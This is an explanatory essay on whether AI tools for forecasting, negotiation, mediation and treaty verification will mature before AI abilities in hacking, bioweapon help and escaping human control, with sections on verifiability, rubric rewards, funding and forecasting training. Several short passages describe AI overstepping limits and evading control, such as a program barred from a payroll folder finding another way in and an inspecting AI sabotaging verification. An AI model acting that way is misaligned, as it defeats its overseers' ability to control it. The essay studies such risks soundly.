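# Whether AI becomes good at coordination before it becomes capable of catastrophe

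## What does it mean for one AI ability to arrive before another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain different abilities at different times. Some could help people who distrust each other foresee problems, make agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Others could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. AI risk researchers have worked a lot on predicting when very advanced systems will appear, and less on predicting which abilities will appear first along the way.

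If two rival governments each fear what the other is building, the question of order is whether they will have dependable AI help with forecasts, bargains and inspections before AI can help someone, in any country, cause mass harm. If they do, the world gets better tools for handling the danger while it is still fairly small; otherwise, it has to manage with roughly the diplomacy it has today. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as having that help.

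### The two sets of abilities

Coordinating abilities are AI skills that help separate parties reach and keep agreements. There are four of them, and each has a humdrum version:

- Forecasting means putting a probability on something that has not happened yet. A café owner asks a system how likely a rail strike is next month before she orders her stock.
- Bargaining means seeking good terms for one side. A system haggles over a used car on the buyer's behalf.
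- Mediation means helping several sides find terms they can all live with. Two neighbours at odds over a fence each tell a system in private what they would settle for, and it proposes a line.
- Treaty verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement. The domestic equivalent is a tenancy inventory, where a system compares photographs from the first and last day and lists the damage.

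The versions that would matter between governments are more ambitious. Forethought, a research group that studies how society might get through rapid AI progress, has proposed several that someone might build. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes forecasts as easy to get as a web search and as good as those of superforecasters, the people with the best measured records in forecasting tournaments. It also describes a neutral system that would work with each side's confidential information to complete complicated negotiations in minutes. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes AI arms inspectors that a state could let into a secret site and trust not to leak what they found.

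Dangerous abilities are AI skills that could contribute to mass harm:

- Offensive cyber work means finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's computers. A system notices that a dental clinic's booking page shows patient records to anyone who changes a digit in the web address.
- Help with biological or chemical weapons often looks like ordinary laboratory advice. A student's yeast culture dies, and a system works out which step went wrong. The worry is the same troubleshooting applied to a pathogen.
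- Acting autonomously against human control means pursuing a goal in ways that people have forbidden or tried to stop. An office program with orders to stay out of the payroll folder finds another way in, because its task needs a file there.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses "loss of control" only for the extreme form of that last case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

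The two sets are named for what people fear or hope for, but a skill in one set can also serve the purpose of the other. Whoever finds the clinic's faulty page can warn the clinic. Forethought concedes that coordination tools could help a small clique seize and hold power, or help one party extort another by making its threats credible. *Defense-favoured coordination tech* calls the general acceleration of such tools "somewhat fraught" for this reason.

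### How developers train a model and measure its reach

Most of the systems in question run on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from text and uses them to produce more text. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. They then refine it. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. For mathematics or computer code, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the program passes its tests. A task is checkable when a computer can score success quickly and cheaply.

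Developers also wrap the finished model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, web search, several attempts or a fixed procedure to follow. A better scaffold can noticeably improve results on a particular task, so a new ability can appear without a new model.

To compare models over time, many researchers use the task horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, set it out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

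P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50 per cent horizon. At t = H the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks both the 50 per cent and the 80 per cent horizon, and the gap between them is wide. For the best systems of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues give just over two hours at 50 per cent and about 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending the same curve to 98 per cent leaves tasks of about a minute. That last figure is only arithmetic, and nobody should lean on it: in a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that it cannot fit a 99 per cent horizon at all without far more tasks, around 300 highly varied ones for each band of task length.

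According to the same note, a horizon of two hours means that the system can replace two hours of a person's labour at the stated success rate, usually in much less time. It is often misread as meaning that the system works alone for two hours.

Using time horizons to judge which ability will arrive first has two further complications. First, horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. At the long-run doubling time METR had then measured, about seven months, a gap of that size amounts to a lag of three to four years, so two abilities can improve equally fast and still arrive years apart. Second, METR's task suite contains nothing that involves repeated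 exchanges with a person. Bargaining and mediation consist almost entirely of such exchanges, so the field's best-known measure is much more informative about hacking than about diplomacy.

### Shown, reliable, adopted

An ability can arrive in three senses: it is demonstrated when it has worked at least once, reliable when it works often enough to depend on, and adopted when the parties who matter use it.

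The date when an ability is first "shown" depends partly on how much someone spends to show it. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, James Tillman describes models that keep improving as they use more computing power on a problem, even far beyond the amounts they used per task in training. If that holds up, a company might find it worthwhile to spend 100 or 10,000 times as much on one important problem as it spent on any single training task. Tillman expects this to bring the most impressive results sooner and to make it harder for evaluators to rule out dangerous abilities. A cheap test may miss an ability that an expensive attempt would reveal. An ability can therefore exist for some time before anyone pays to show it, and may then stay too expensive for routine use.

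The reliability an AI needs depends on the job. METR points out that some tasks are only worth handing over at success rates of 98 per cent or more. Even that may be too low for arms inspection. An AI inspector that checks fifty sites a week and wrongly reports a breach in 2 per cent of its checks will make about one false accusation a week. Laboratory scores also tend to overstate reliability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", where systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in practice.

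Adoption has its own delays. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which most failures happen after an organisation has decided to adopt something, while it is trying to put it to use. The delays vary a lot by field. AI coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release, according to Bengio and colleagues, while medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the wider dispute over how quickly AI will be adopted. People who expect fast uptake cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, while people who expect slow uptake cite regulation, liability and the difficulty of reorganising institutions. Electricity, for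 example, took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Neither ChatGPT nor electricity seems much like a coordination tool that rival governments would have to accept together.

An invented case shows how much the choice of stage matters. Two states, Norvia and Palen, fear each other's missile sites. Engineers are developing an AI inspector that could read sensors at the sites and report breaches without revealing anything else. Meanwhile, a criminal gang is interested in AI systems that might black out a city.

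| Stage | AI inspector | AI attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| Reliable | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| Adopted | Year 9 | Year 3 |

The gang does not wait for reliability. It runs a system that fails nine times out of ten and keeps trying. The two parliaments, for their part, spend five years arguing over the inspector after it already works. Anyone who follows laboratory results will report that the coordinating ability came first, at both "shown" and "reliable". Anyone living in the blacked-out city will report the opposite. They agree about every date in the table and still disagree about which ability came first. (Other invented numbers would give other patterns, of course, and real abilities build up gradually instead of landing in a particular year.)

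### Why the order matters

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, makes the fullest case for studying the order in which AI abilities arrive. It criticizes the habit of imagining that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will arrive in a world otherwise like the present one. In a forum post about the essay, Vaintrob calls this "present reality + AGI" and thinks it could be a big mistake. Earlier AI systems may have changed who holds power and what tools are available by the time AGI arrives, and much of the preparation people do now could then be nearly worthless.

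The essay sketches three trajectories, each of which calls for different work today.

In the "silent intelligence explosion" scenario, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. Superintelligent agents, possibly outside human control, then appear suddenly, while institutions are still much like today's. In this scenario, preparing to automate safety research seems especially important. Preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worth trying, and most other problems can wait until superintelligent AI can help with them.

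In the "turbocharged economy" scenario, AI agents take on increasingly large tasks across many industries. Growth and research speed up, some people become immensely rich, many lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability. By the time the intelligence explosion comes, AI is a far larger political issue, and governments may have fallen behind industry. Forethought's newsletter article *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* concludes that plans needing strong political will might become more realistic, and that someone should prepare for governments that cannot keep up with private groups.

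In the "epistemics first" scenario ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), people come to use AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate before the most powerful agents exist. Large-scale agreements that look hopeless now may become feasible. In that case, the work for today is to prepare for ambitious coordination, rely less on plans that assume people will keep making decisions as they do now, and guard against AI assistants that mislead their users.

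The coordinating abilities clearly come first only in "epistemics first". On the silent path, the dangerous ability to act autonomously against human control may well come before them. In the turbocharged economy, either kind of ability could come first.

The order also matters for verifying international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checking compliance could be quite difficult if countries turn to agreements only once highly capable AI exists. Technology might change faster than inspectors can follow, and a superintelligent system might invent ways to make advanced chips that monitoring of today's supply chain would miss. AI could also strengthen inspections, unless the inspecting system has goals that lead it to sabotage them.

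Many people would call all this a distraction, reasoning that if AGI settles everything, it makes more sense to work on AGI directly. Forethought identifies two beliefs that could support this view. One is that progress to AGI will be too fast for earlier systems to spread and change much. The other is that people worried about AI have unusual leverage on the silent path, where few others would be paying attention and the stakes would be extreme.

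Forethought responds to the claim about speed by arguing that existing systems already seem close to the kind that could transform important things, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that uptake can be sudden once a product is good enough. Footnotes in the newsletter edition add that some tools need few direct users. Journalists could consult automated forecasts and pass the results on to everyone, much as weather services do with satellite data. Forethought responds to the claim about leverage by arguing that other paths also offer extra leverage, partly because only people alive before an early change can shape it, and that in practice the proposals for the silent path often seem underwhelming. It acknowledges that this last point is a subjective judgement.

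The reply about speed is a good reason to think something large will probably change before AGI, but it does much less to show that the change will be better coordination, since much faster economic growth would fit the same evidence. An early advance in coordination also might not be good for everyone. A commenter under Lizka Vaintrob's post worried that an authoritarian-leaning government could get the best strategic tools first and use them to entrench itself, perhaps without the public ever learning that the tools existed.

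For judging the likely order, Forethought offers five factors, which translate into fairly plain questions about any pair of abilities:

- What technical advances does each one still need?
- Who is already putting attention and money into it, or will have a reason to later?
- How long will it take to get from a working system to a changed world?
- Does the existence of one make it likely that the other already exists?
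- Could people deliberately speed one of them up?

The essay leaves the detailed answers to later work. It leans towards expecting changes in how people understand the world and coordinate before anything like superintelligent agents, but it calls this tentative and expresses more confidence that the question matters.

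## Why do some AI skills improve faster than others?

Much of the difference depends on whether a computer can score the work and whether anybody will pay for it. Automatic scoring lets a model practise on an enormous scale, and paying customers give developers a reason to set up that practice. Software has both advantages, while treaty verification has very little of either.

### One round of training

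Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing programs. A round of reinforcement learning with automatic scoring goes roughly like this:

1. The training system gives the model a faulty program, say one that miscounts the days between two dates. It holds back a set of tests that a correct program would pass.
2. The model makes several attempts, perhaps eight. In each one it writes out some reasoning and then a repaired program.
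3. A computer runs the eight programs against the tests. It gives a 1 to any program that passes them all and a 0 to the rest.
4. The training system compares each score with the average for the group.
5. It slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, so that text like that of the above-average attempts becomes more likely and text like that of the others becomes less likely.

Then the next task comes up, and the cycle repeats a vast number of times.

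One common recipe, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the comparison in step 4 with this formula:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the score of one attempt, m is the average of the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If two of the eight programs pass, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each success then gets a push of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the round. Partial credit helps here, because a program that passes seven tests out of ten can then beat one that passes two.

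Step 3 matters most for the pace of progress. Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that when people have to score a model's attempts, the developer can pay for only so many, the scoring takes time, and harder tasks need scarcer experts. When scoring is automatic, the main limit is computing power, which the leading developers have plenty of.

Automatic scoring is also useful after training, since a system can attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Someone breaking into a server needs little or no separate scoring, because the server's response shows which attempt worked. A negotiator can't test a thousand opening offers on a real counterpart, who would probably end the talks after one or two.

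### What makes a task easy to practise

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check a solution. (A "verifier" here is anything that checks an answer, and has nothing to do with treaties.) He lists five properties that help:

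- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Graded scores: the check can rank several solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku does well on nearly all of these, since it takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Wei's opposite example is dietary advice. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

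In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy explains a similar idea in terms of practice. A model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Wei doesn't list the ability to start again, but it matters a great deal for diplomacy. A developer can restore a practice server after every attack, so a model can attack it ten thousand times, but nobody can restore two governments to the state they were in before talks collapsed. Where practice is impossible, Karpathy thinks a skill has to come from imitating people or carry over from other training, so he expects creative and strategic work to lag.

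A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner gives the example of a chemist asking whether a reaction will produce a certain substance. The question has a yes-or-no answer, but finding it takes a real experiment. Writing a poem that meets a list of constraints has no single right answer, but a computer can check the constraints immediately.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics and good sets of tests for code. Kim points out in *rethinking verifiability* that a programming task may come with its own tests, so the model can check its work on the problem somebody wants solved, while the answer key for competition mathematics exists only for the practice problems. Forecasting is more like mathematics in this respect, because plenty of past questions have known answers but no one can look up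 the answer to a question about next year. Even software tests involve choices, and Keles, in an essay Wei recommends, doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system.

Wei's main evidence for the "law" is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few of them. The record is therefore good evidence that AI quickly gets good at tasks that are easy to check, but much weaker evidence about how slowly it improves at other tasks. The law also applies only to tasks that are possible to solve, which makes it harder to refute.

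The law also fits poorly with METR's finding that AI is far worse at operating a computer by sight than at software tasks, but is improving at a similar rate in both. Difficulty in checking results may put a skill years behind without slowing its improvement.

### Eight skills against the criteria

The ratings below are rough judgements, and a specialist could quarrel with several of them.

| Skill | Do people agree on success? | How quickly does a score arrive? | How noisy is the score? | Can it rank attempts? |
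|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mostly, once someone has written tests | Seconds | Low, though tests miss some faults | Yes, by tests passed or speed |
| Offensive cyber work | Yes: the attacker got in or did not | Seconds to minutes on a practice network | Low | Partly, by stages completed |
| Laboratory biology | Usually | Days or weeks at the bench; seconds for written questions | High: experiments fail for stray reasons | Often, for example by yield |
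| Forecasting | Yes, if the question is well worded | At once for past events; after the event for new ones | High for one question, lower over hundreds | Yes, by Brier score |
| Bargaining | Yes in a game with set payoffs; not in diplomacy | Seconds in a game; perhaps years in diplomacy | Low in a game, high in diplomacy | Yes in a game |
| Mediation | Sometimes, if both sides rate the result | Minutes for ratings; years for a lasting settlement | High | Roughly, by ratings |
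| Strategic advice | Rarely | Years, if ever | Very high: nobody sees how the other choice would have gone | Hardly |
| Treaty verification | Yes in an exercise with planted breaches; not on how much doubt to tolerate | Quickly in an exercise; perhaps never in the field | High: successful cheating leaves no record | Partly, by breaches found |

It would be easy to conclude that dangerous skills are checkable and coordinating skills are not. The table doesn't really support that. Offensive cyber work is about as checkable as anything could be, and it sits next to software for good reason, since both involve getting a computer to do something and seeing at once whether it did. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), give doubling times of seven months for software abilities and five for cybersecurity. (The first figure is the same as METR's long-run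 average, and progress since 2024 has been quicker.)

The skills needed to make biological weapons are harder for AI to practise than hacking. A model can practise on written questions about laboratory methods, which can be graded with an answer key, but real experiments are slow because cells take time to grow, and each measurement uses materials and takes someone's time. Wei thinks progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. So if AI does give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, much of that help will probably come from broad knowledge and good troubleshooting advice, and little from the kind of mass practice that makes a model good at hacking.

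The third dangerous ability, acting against human control, doesn't fit in the table because hardly anyone would train for it on purpose. But it draws on skills that developers do want agents to have, such as using tools, recovering from setbacks and keeping going over many steps. Toner describes developers looking for tasks of this kind that a computer can mark. An agent trained extensively to get around obstacles may also try to get around prohibitions.

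How easily bargaining can be scored depends on the setting. If the buyer of the used car would pay up to £5,000 and the seller would accept £4,000, a sale at £4,400 is worth £600 to the buyer and £400 to the seller. A computer can score a million such sales overnight. Talks between governments are harder to score because nobody has written down what each outcome is worth. Each side hides its limits, and a deal's value may depend partly on how it looks to voters at home. A model could become excellent at haggling over cars without any practice at judging these unstated values, which is what makes diplomacy hard.

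Treaty verification is also difficult because the other side may be trying to fool the inspector. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one that somebody else controls and wants to vouch for. When you control the system, an error usually comes to light eventually, but another party that cheats well produces the same readings as an honest one, so the inspector gets no signal that anything went wrong.

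There is also no agreed pass mark. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections also created opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, so no automatic score could have marked either one correct.

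Success at some parts of verifying an AI agreement is much easier to measure than success at the whole job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists open technical problems such as reading the data that passes between AI chips and working out whether the chips ran only the program their owner declared. A team could plant violations on a test cluster and count how many a system finds. The working paper says that experience in computer security would be especially useful for this research. Training that makes AI better at breaking into computers may therefore also make it better at parts of an inspection, but not at deciding what to do when a reading is ambiguous.

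### Can a rubric replace an automatic score?

When a task has no automatic score, a developer can ask another model to grade the work. A model can grade almost anything, including work it couldn't produce itself, just as plenty of people who can't draw can tell a good logo from a bad one. But Toner points out that nothing guarantees the grades will match what the developer cares about. The developer has to check this separately for each kind of task.

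A rubric gives the judge a narrower job. Someone writes a list of criteria for the task and gives each a weight, and the judge decides which of them an answer meets. In simplified form the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary automatic score is just the case with one criterion, namely that the answer matches the correct one.

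For the two neighbours with the disputed fence, a rubric for the mediator's draft might give 3 points for covering every complaint, 2 for specifying a measured line and 5 for revealing nothing that either neighbour said in private. A draft that does everything except specify the line scores 0.8. One that covers the complaints and specifies the line but reveals something said in private scores 0.5. These scores give the model feedback within minutes, whereas it would take several years to see whether the neighbours stayed on good terms.

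Researchers have had some success using rubrics to score answers to open-ended questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that combined automatic scores for problems with fixed answers and rubric scores for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone. The survey also covers QuRL, which uses material from the web to build a separate rubric for each open-ended question. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites expert rubrics for testing models on high-stakes professional reasoning, and newer work that also uses rubrics for training.

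Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, propose turning specialists' feedback into rubrics for training agents. Their reward is "dense", meaning the agent gets feedback along the way instead of a single mark at the end. That would suit a long negotiation, where the final result gives little indication of which of forty messages caused a failure. They prepared the paper for a conference on AI in finance, which suggests that some of the demand for this kind of training comes from that industry.

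All of this probably narrows the gap, but by less than it seems, partly because rubrics also improve the skills that were already ahead. The survey describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in mathematical reasoning, which a right-or-wrong score would miss, and it concludes that rubrics supplement automatic scores as well as replace them.

A rubric also works best for qualities that an expert can recognise on the page, such as completeness, clarity or discretion. An expert cannot tell from the text alone whether two parliaments will ratify an agreement or whether it will survive a change of government, so a rubric can only record what experts believe about these outcomes. If they are mistaken, the model learns their mistake, and with enough practice it may also learn to score higher without doing the job any better. Toner notes that the areas with automatic scores are often the ones where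 AI can go far beyond people, as it did in the board game Go, where a system could keep improving by playing against itself. An AI mediator trained on expert opinion has no equally clear way to surpass the experts.

The other hope is that training on some skills will improve others. Models that learned to reason on mathematics and code seem to have picked up general habits, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into parts. Researchers don't have a principled account of when this happens. Toner's best guess is that developers will find automatic scores for only a small proportion of what they want AI to do, but that models will generalise well enough to learn many other tasks from small collections of hand-picked examples, where small could mean hundreds or thousands for each area. If she is right, developers could build a good AI mediator without a perfect way to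 score mediation, but someone would have to be paid to assemble the examples.

### Who pays for which skill

Demand is clearest for coding. Toner calls it a very lucrative use for language models, and AI companies employ many people who can judge the results. The companies also use coding agents themselves, since a better agent helps them build the next model.

Companies and governments both pay for security work. Companies want to find the holes in their systems before criminals do. The American military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that protect open-source software. The grant-finding site Granted AI lists a top prize of $4 million for the 2025 final. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, issued a call for cybersecurity proposals in May 2026 under the title *Safeguarded AI*. These buyers want defence, but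 some of their money pays for skill at finding weaknesses, which attackers can use too.

Even so, some areas get little funding. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropy spends about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested each year in making AI more capable, and that almost none of that dollar goes to work on the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. (The comparison leaves out what companies and governments spend on security themselves, so it isn't a ratio of attack to defence.) DARPA (2026) describes some national security problems, such as acting faster than people can supervise or working safely with old equipment, as "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer industry no immediate commercial payoff.

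Drug companies will pay for AI that helps with laboratory work in biology, and some of those skills could also help someone make a weapon without having paid for their development.

Forecasts sell quite well. According to Hürriyet Daily News, hedge funds are the quickest buyers, because they can move fast when they see a chance of profit. One forecasting company, Mantic, supplies a large American firm with scenarios of how regulation in its industry might develop, and has also worked for the British government. The newspaper also reports that one of the founders of another company, Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. (It gives no figure for the people who lost their $35.)

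A hedge fund pays for a forecast largely because its competitors don't have it, but a forecast helps two governments coordinate when both have it and trust it. Commercial demand could produce excellent forecasting systems that stay private for years. Preseen's other founder told the newspaper that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems.

Negotiation has an obvious commercial use, since any firm that buys supplies has to haggle over them. The largest public investment here is from ARIA, whose *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme for tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another when neither can assume the other is honest. The tools are meant to work out what a user wants, negotiate a joint policy with other agents, design a secure procedure for carrying it out and produce a convincing report that everyone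 followed it. ARIA plans to test them in an "arena" with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Some agents will try to complete tasks without breaking their users' rules, such as not leaking certain data, and others will enter purely to make them fail. Each agent attempting the tasks gets separate scores for usefulness and security.

ARIA is using this money partly to pay for a way of scoring negotiation, and it lists reinforcement learning among the methods that teams might use. Money can make a skill easier to check, because a buyer can pay for the tests, examples or arena that the skill lacks. The results may still take a while to reach users, since ARIA doesn't expect to invite proposals on adoption until mid-2027.

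### The smallest market

A company might buy a forecast or a negotiating agent, but it has little use for AI that checks whether China or the United States is keeping a treaty. States are almost the only buyers of treaty verification, and they have bought very little AI for it.

Most of the reported activity has come from private donors. In 2024 three of them funded work on hardware that could reveal how its owner uses it without exposing confidential information. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) gives the total as $4.1 million: $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. It lists nine grants, ranging from $22,000 to about $1.2 million. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* stated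 that Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for similar work.

These sums are tiny by the industry's standards. Longview notes that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their models. A single $200 million model would cost nearly fifty times as much as the whole 2024 round, which was about the size of the top prize in DARPA's hacking contest.

Economists would call a good inspection tool a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose one costs $100 million to develop and is worth $30 million to each of ten governments. The benefits would total $300 million, but any government that paid for the tool alone would lose $70 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A company can't easily step in either. It would have only a handful of customers, and they might insist on seeing the design, because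 a state has good reason to distrust a sealed device that its rival approved. There is also no market for the tool until a treaty is under discussion, and governments hesitate to propose a treaty they can't check.

Ordinary commercial security does less to close this gap than one might hope. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work as of early 2025. They explain that a cloud company's customers normally trust at least one of the chip designer, the manufacturer and the cloud company itself. But an arms inspector has to consider that a government may have ordered all three to lie.

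The United States and AI companies will pay for some parts of an inspection system because they have their own uses for them. Longview says chips that can prove their location would help the United States enforce its export controls. It also says better hardware security would protect valuable models from theft, which is why AI companies were hiring people to work on it. But these buyers don't particularly need the part that a rival state would trust.

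Official interest may be picking up. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with a set of recommendations. Fist and colleagues, whose article comes from that set, want the United States to develop verification technology faster. IFP's full report suggests using the government's talks with China to prepare verification measures. ARIA, however, judged in the second version of its Safeguarded AI programme thesis that countries had become less likely to agree in time on letting powerful AI operate only behind "gatekeeper" safeguards.

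### What markets will and won't supply

An economist might say that much of this worry is unnecessary, because if forecasting and negotiation tools are useful, people will pay for them and companies will build them, as they already do. Forethought agrees with much of this. It expects market forces to produce valuable applications soon after they become possible, and finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. Extra effort might speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months.

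The reply is strongest for forecasting, which has buyers and whose accuracy can eventually be checked. It is also fairly strong for bargaining, though customers pay for agents that get them better deals. That skill can be useful in a negotiation between states, but a mediator has to serve both parties, which a skilled bargainer on each side does not do. Both parties have to agree on the mediator and somebody has to pay for it, so it is slower to sell.

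The reply hardly works for treaty verification. Forethought thinks that applications with weaker commercial incentives, or ones that people find harder to picture, could arrive many months or even years sooner if someone made the effort. Among other methods, it recommends writing better performance tests. A good test gives developers a target and can give a model something to practise on.

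## How good is AI at forecasting, and how is it trained when answers come late?

Forecasting is easier to measure than the other coordination abilities, and AI systems have been competing against strong human forecasters since 2024. On ordinary questions about the next few months, the best systems are now roughly as accurate as the best people. There is much less evidence about how well AI makes forecasts that would help two rivals decide whether to sign an agreement.

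### Keeping score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

where each p is a probability and each o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a system gives the café owner four forecasts. It puts a rail strike at 80 per cent and a street festival at 90 per cent, and both happen. It puts a rise in coffee prices at 30 per cent and a road closure at 60 per cent, and neither happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.125. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50 per cent.

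The score rewards honest forecasts. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying it is certain.

Some researchers convert the Brier score to a Brier Index, on which higher is better. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives the formula as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The café owner's system would get about 65, and always saying 50 per cent would get 50.

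Superforecasters are the human standard for forecasting. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in a 2026 Hindustan Times article on AI forecasters, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### Getting answers without waiting for them

A developer can score an AI's repair of a program in seconds, but has to wait until March to score its forecast about a March election. Waiting several months for that forecast yields only one result.

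That result is noisy too. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and one model forecasts 60 per cent while an overconfident one forecasts 90. If the event happens, the overconfident model gets the better (lower) score, 0.01 against 0.16. If it doesn't, the overconfident model does much worse, 0.81 against 0.36. The accurate model has the better average score, 0.24 against 0.33, but training on any single event is more likely to reward the overconfident one.

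Developers therefore need thousands of questions with known answers, and they get most of them from the past. A language model's knowledge stops at some date, so it can still make genuine forecasts about events that everybody else has already read about. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, this way:

1. They chose a date and gathered news articles published before it.
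2. An automated process used these articles to write a yes-or-no question about something due to be settled in the following days or weeks.
3. The model read only the earlier articles and made four separate forecasts.
4. A second language model, which took no part in the training, read later articles and established what had happened.
5. The training process scored the four forecasts and adjusted the model towards those that beat the group's average.

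After the model was trained on 5,120 of these questions, its Brier score on 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size that lacked this training did worse, scoring 0.211. The starting score was hardly better than answering 50 per cent to every question, so some of the improvement may have been fairly easy to get. Turtel and his colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, which builds forecasting systems, but they have released the model and data for others to check.

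Good questions are also scarce. People have to write the ones on prediction markets, and most of those have yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right half the time with bad reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) instead used language models to write questions from about 248,000 dated news articles. One model drafted three questions per article. Another removed those that were ambiguous or didn't concern the future, chose the best of the rest and edited out hints about the answer. This reduced about 745,000 drafts to 52,000 training questions. A lucky guess is much less likely on an open-ended question such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which the same process produced from a later article.

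Chandak and colleagues tried three rewards, and two of them trained the model badly. The model had to name an answer and state its confidence, q. Rewarding only correct answers made its stated probabilities worse than having none. The second reward was a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. It gave 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A correct answer at 5 per cent confidence therefore earned only about 0.1, so the model learned not to guess when it was unsure, and it answered "Unknown" to about 40 per cent of questions. The third reward added a full point for any correct answer, which cut that to about 4 per cent.

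The finished model is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On questions from May to August 2025, it scored better than an open model with 120 billion parameters, although some larger models named the right answer more often.

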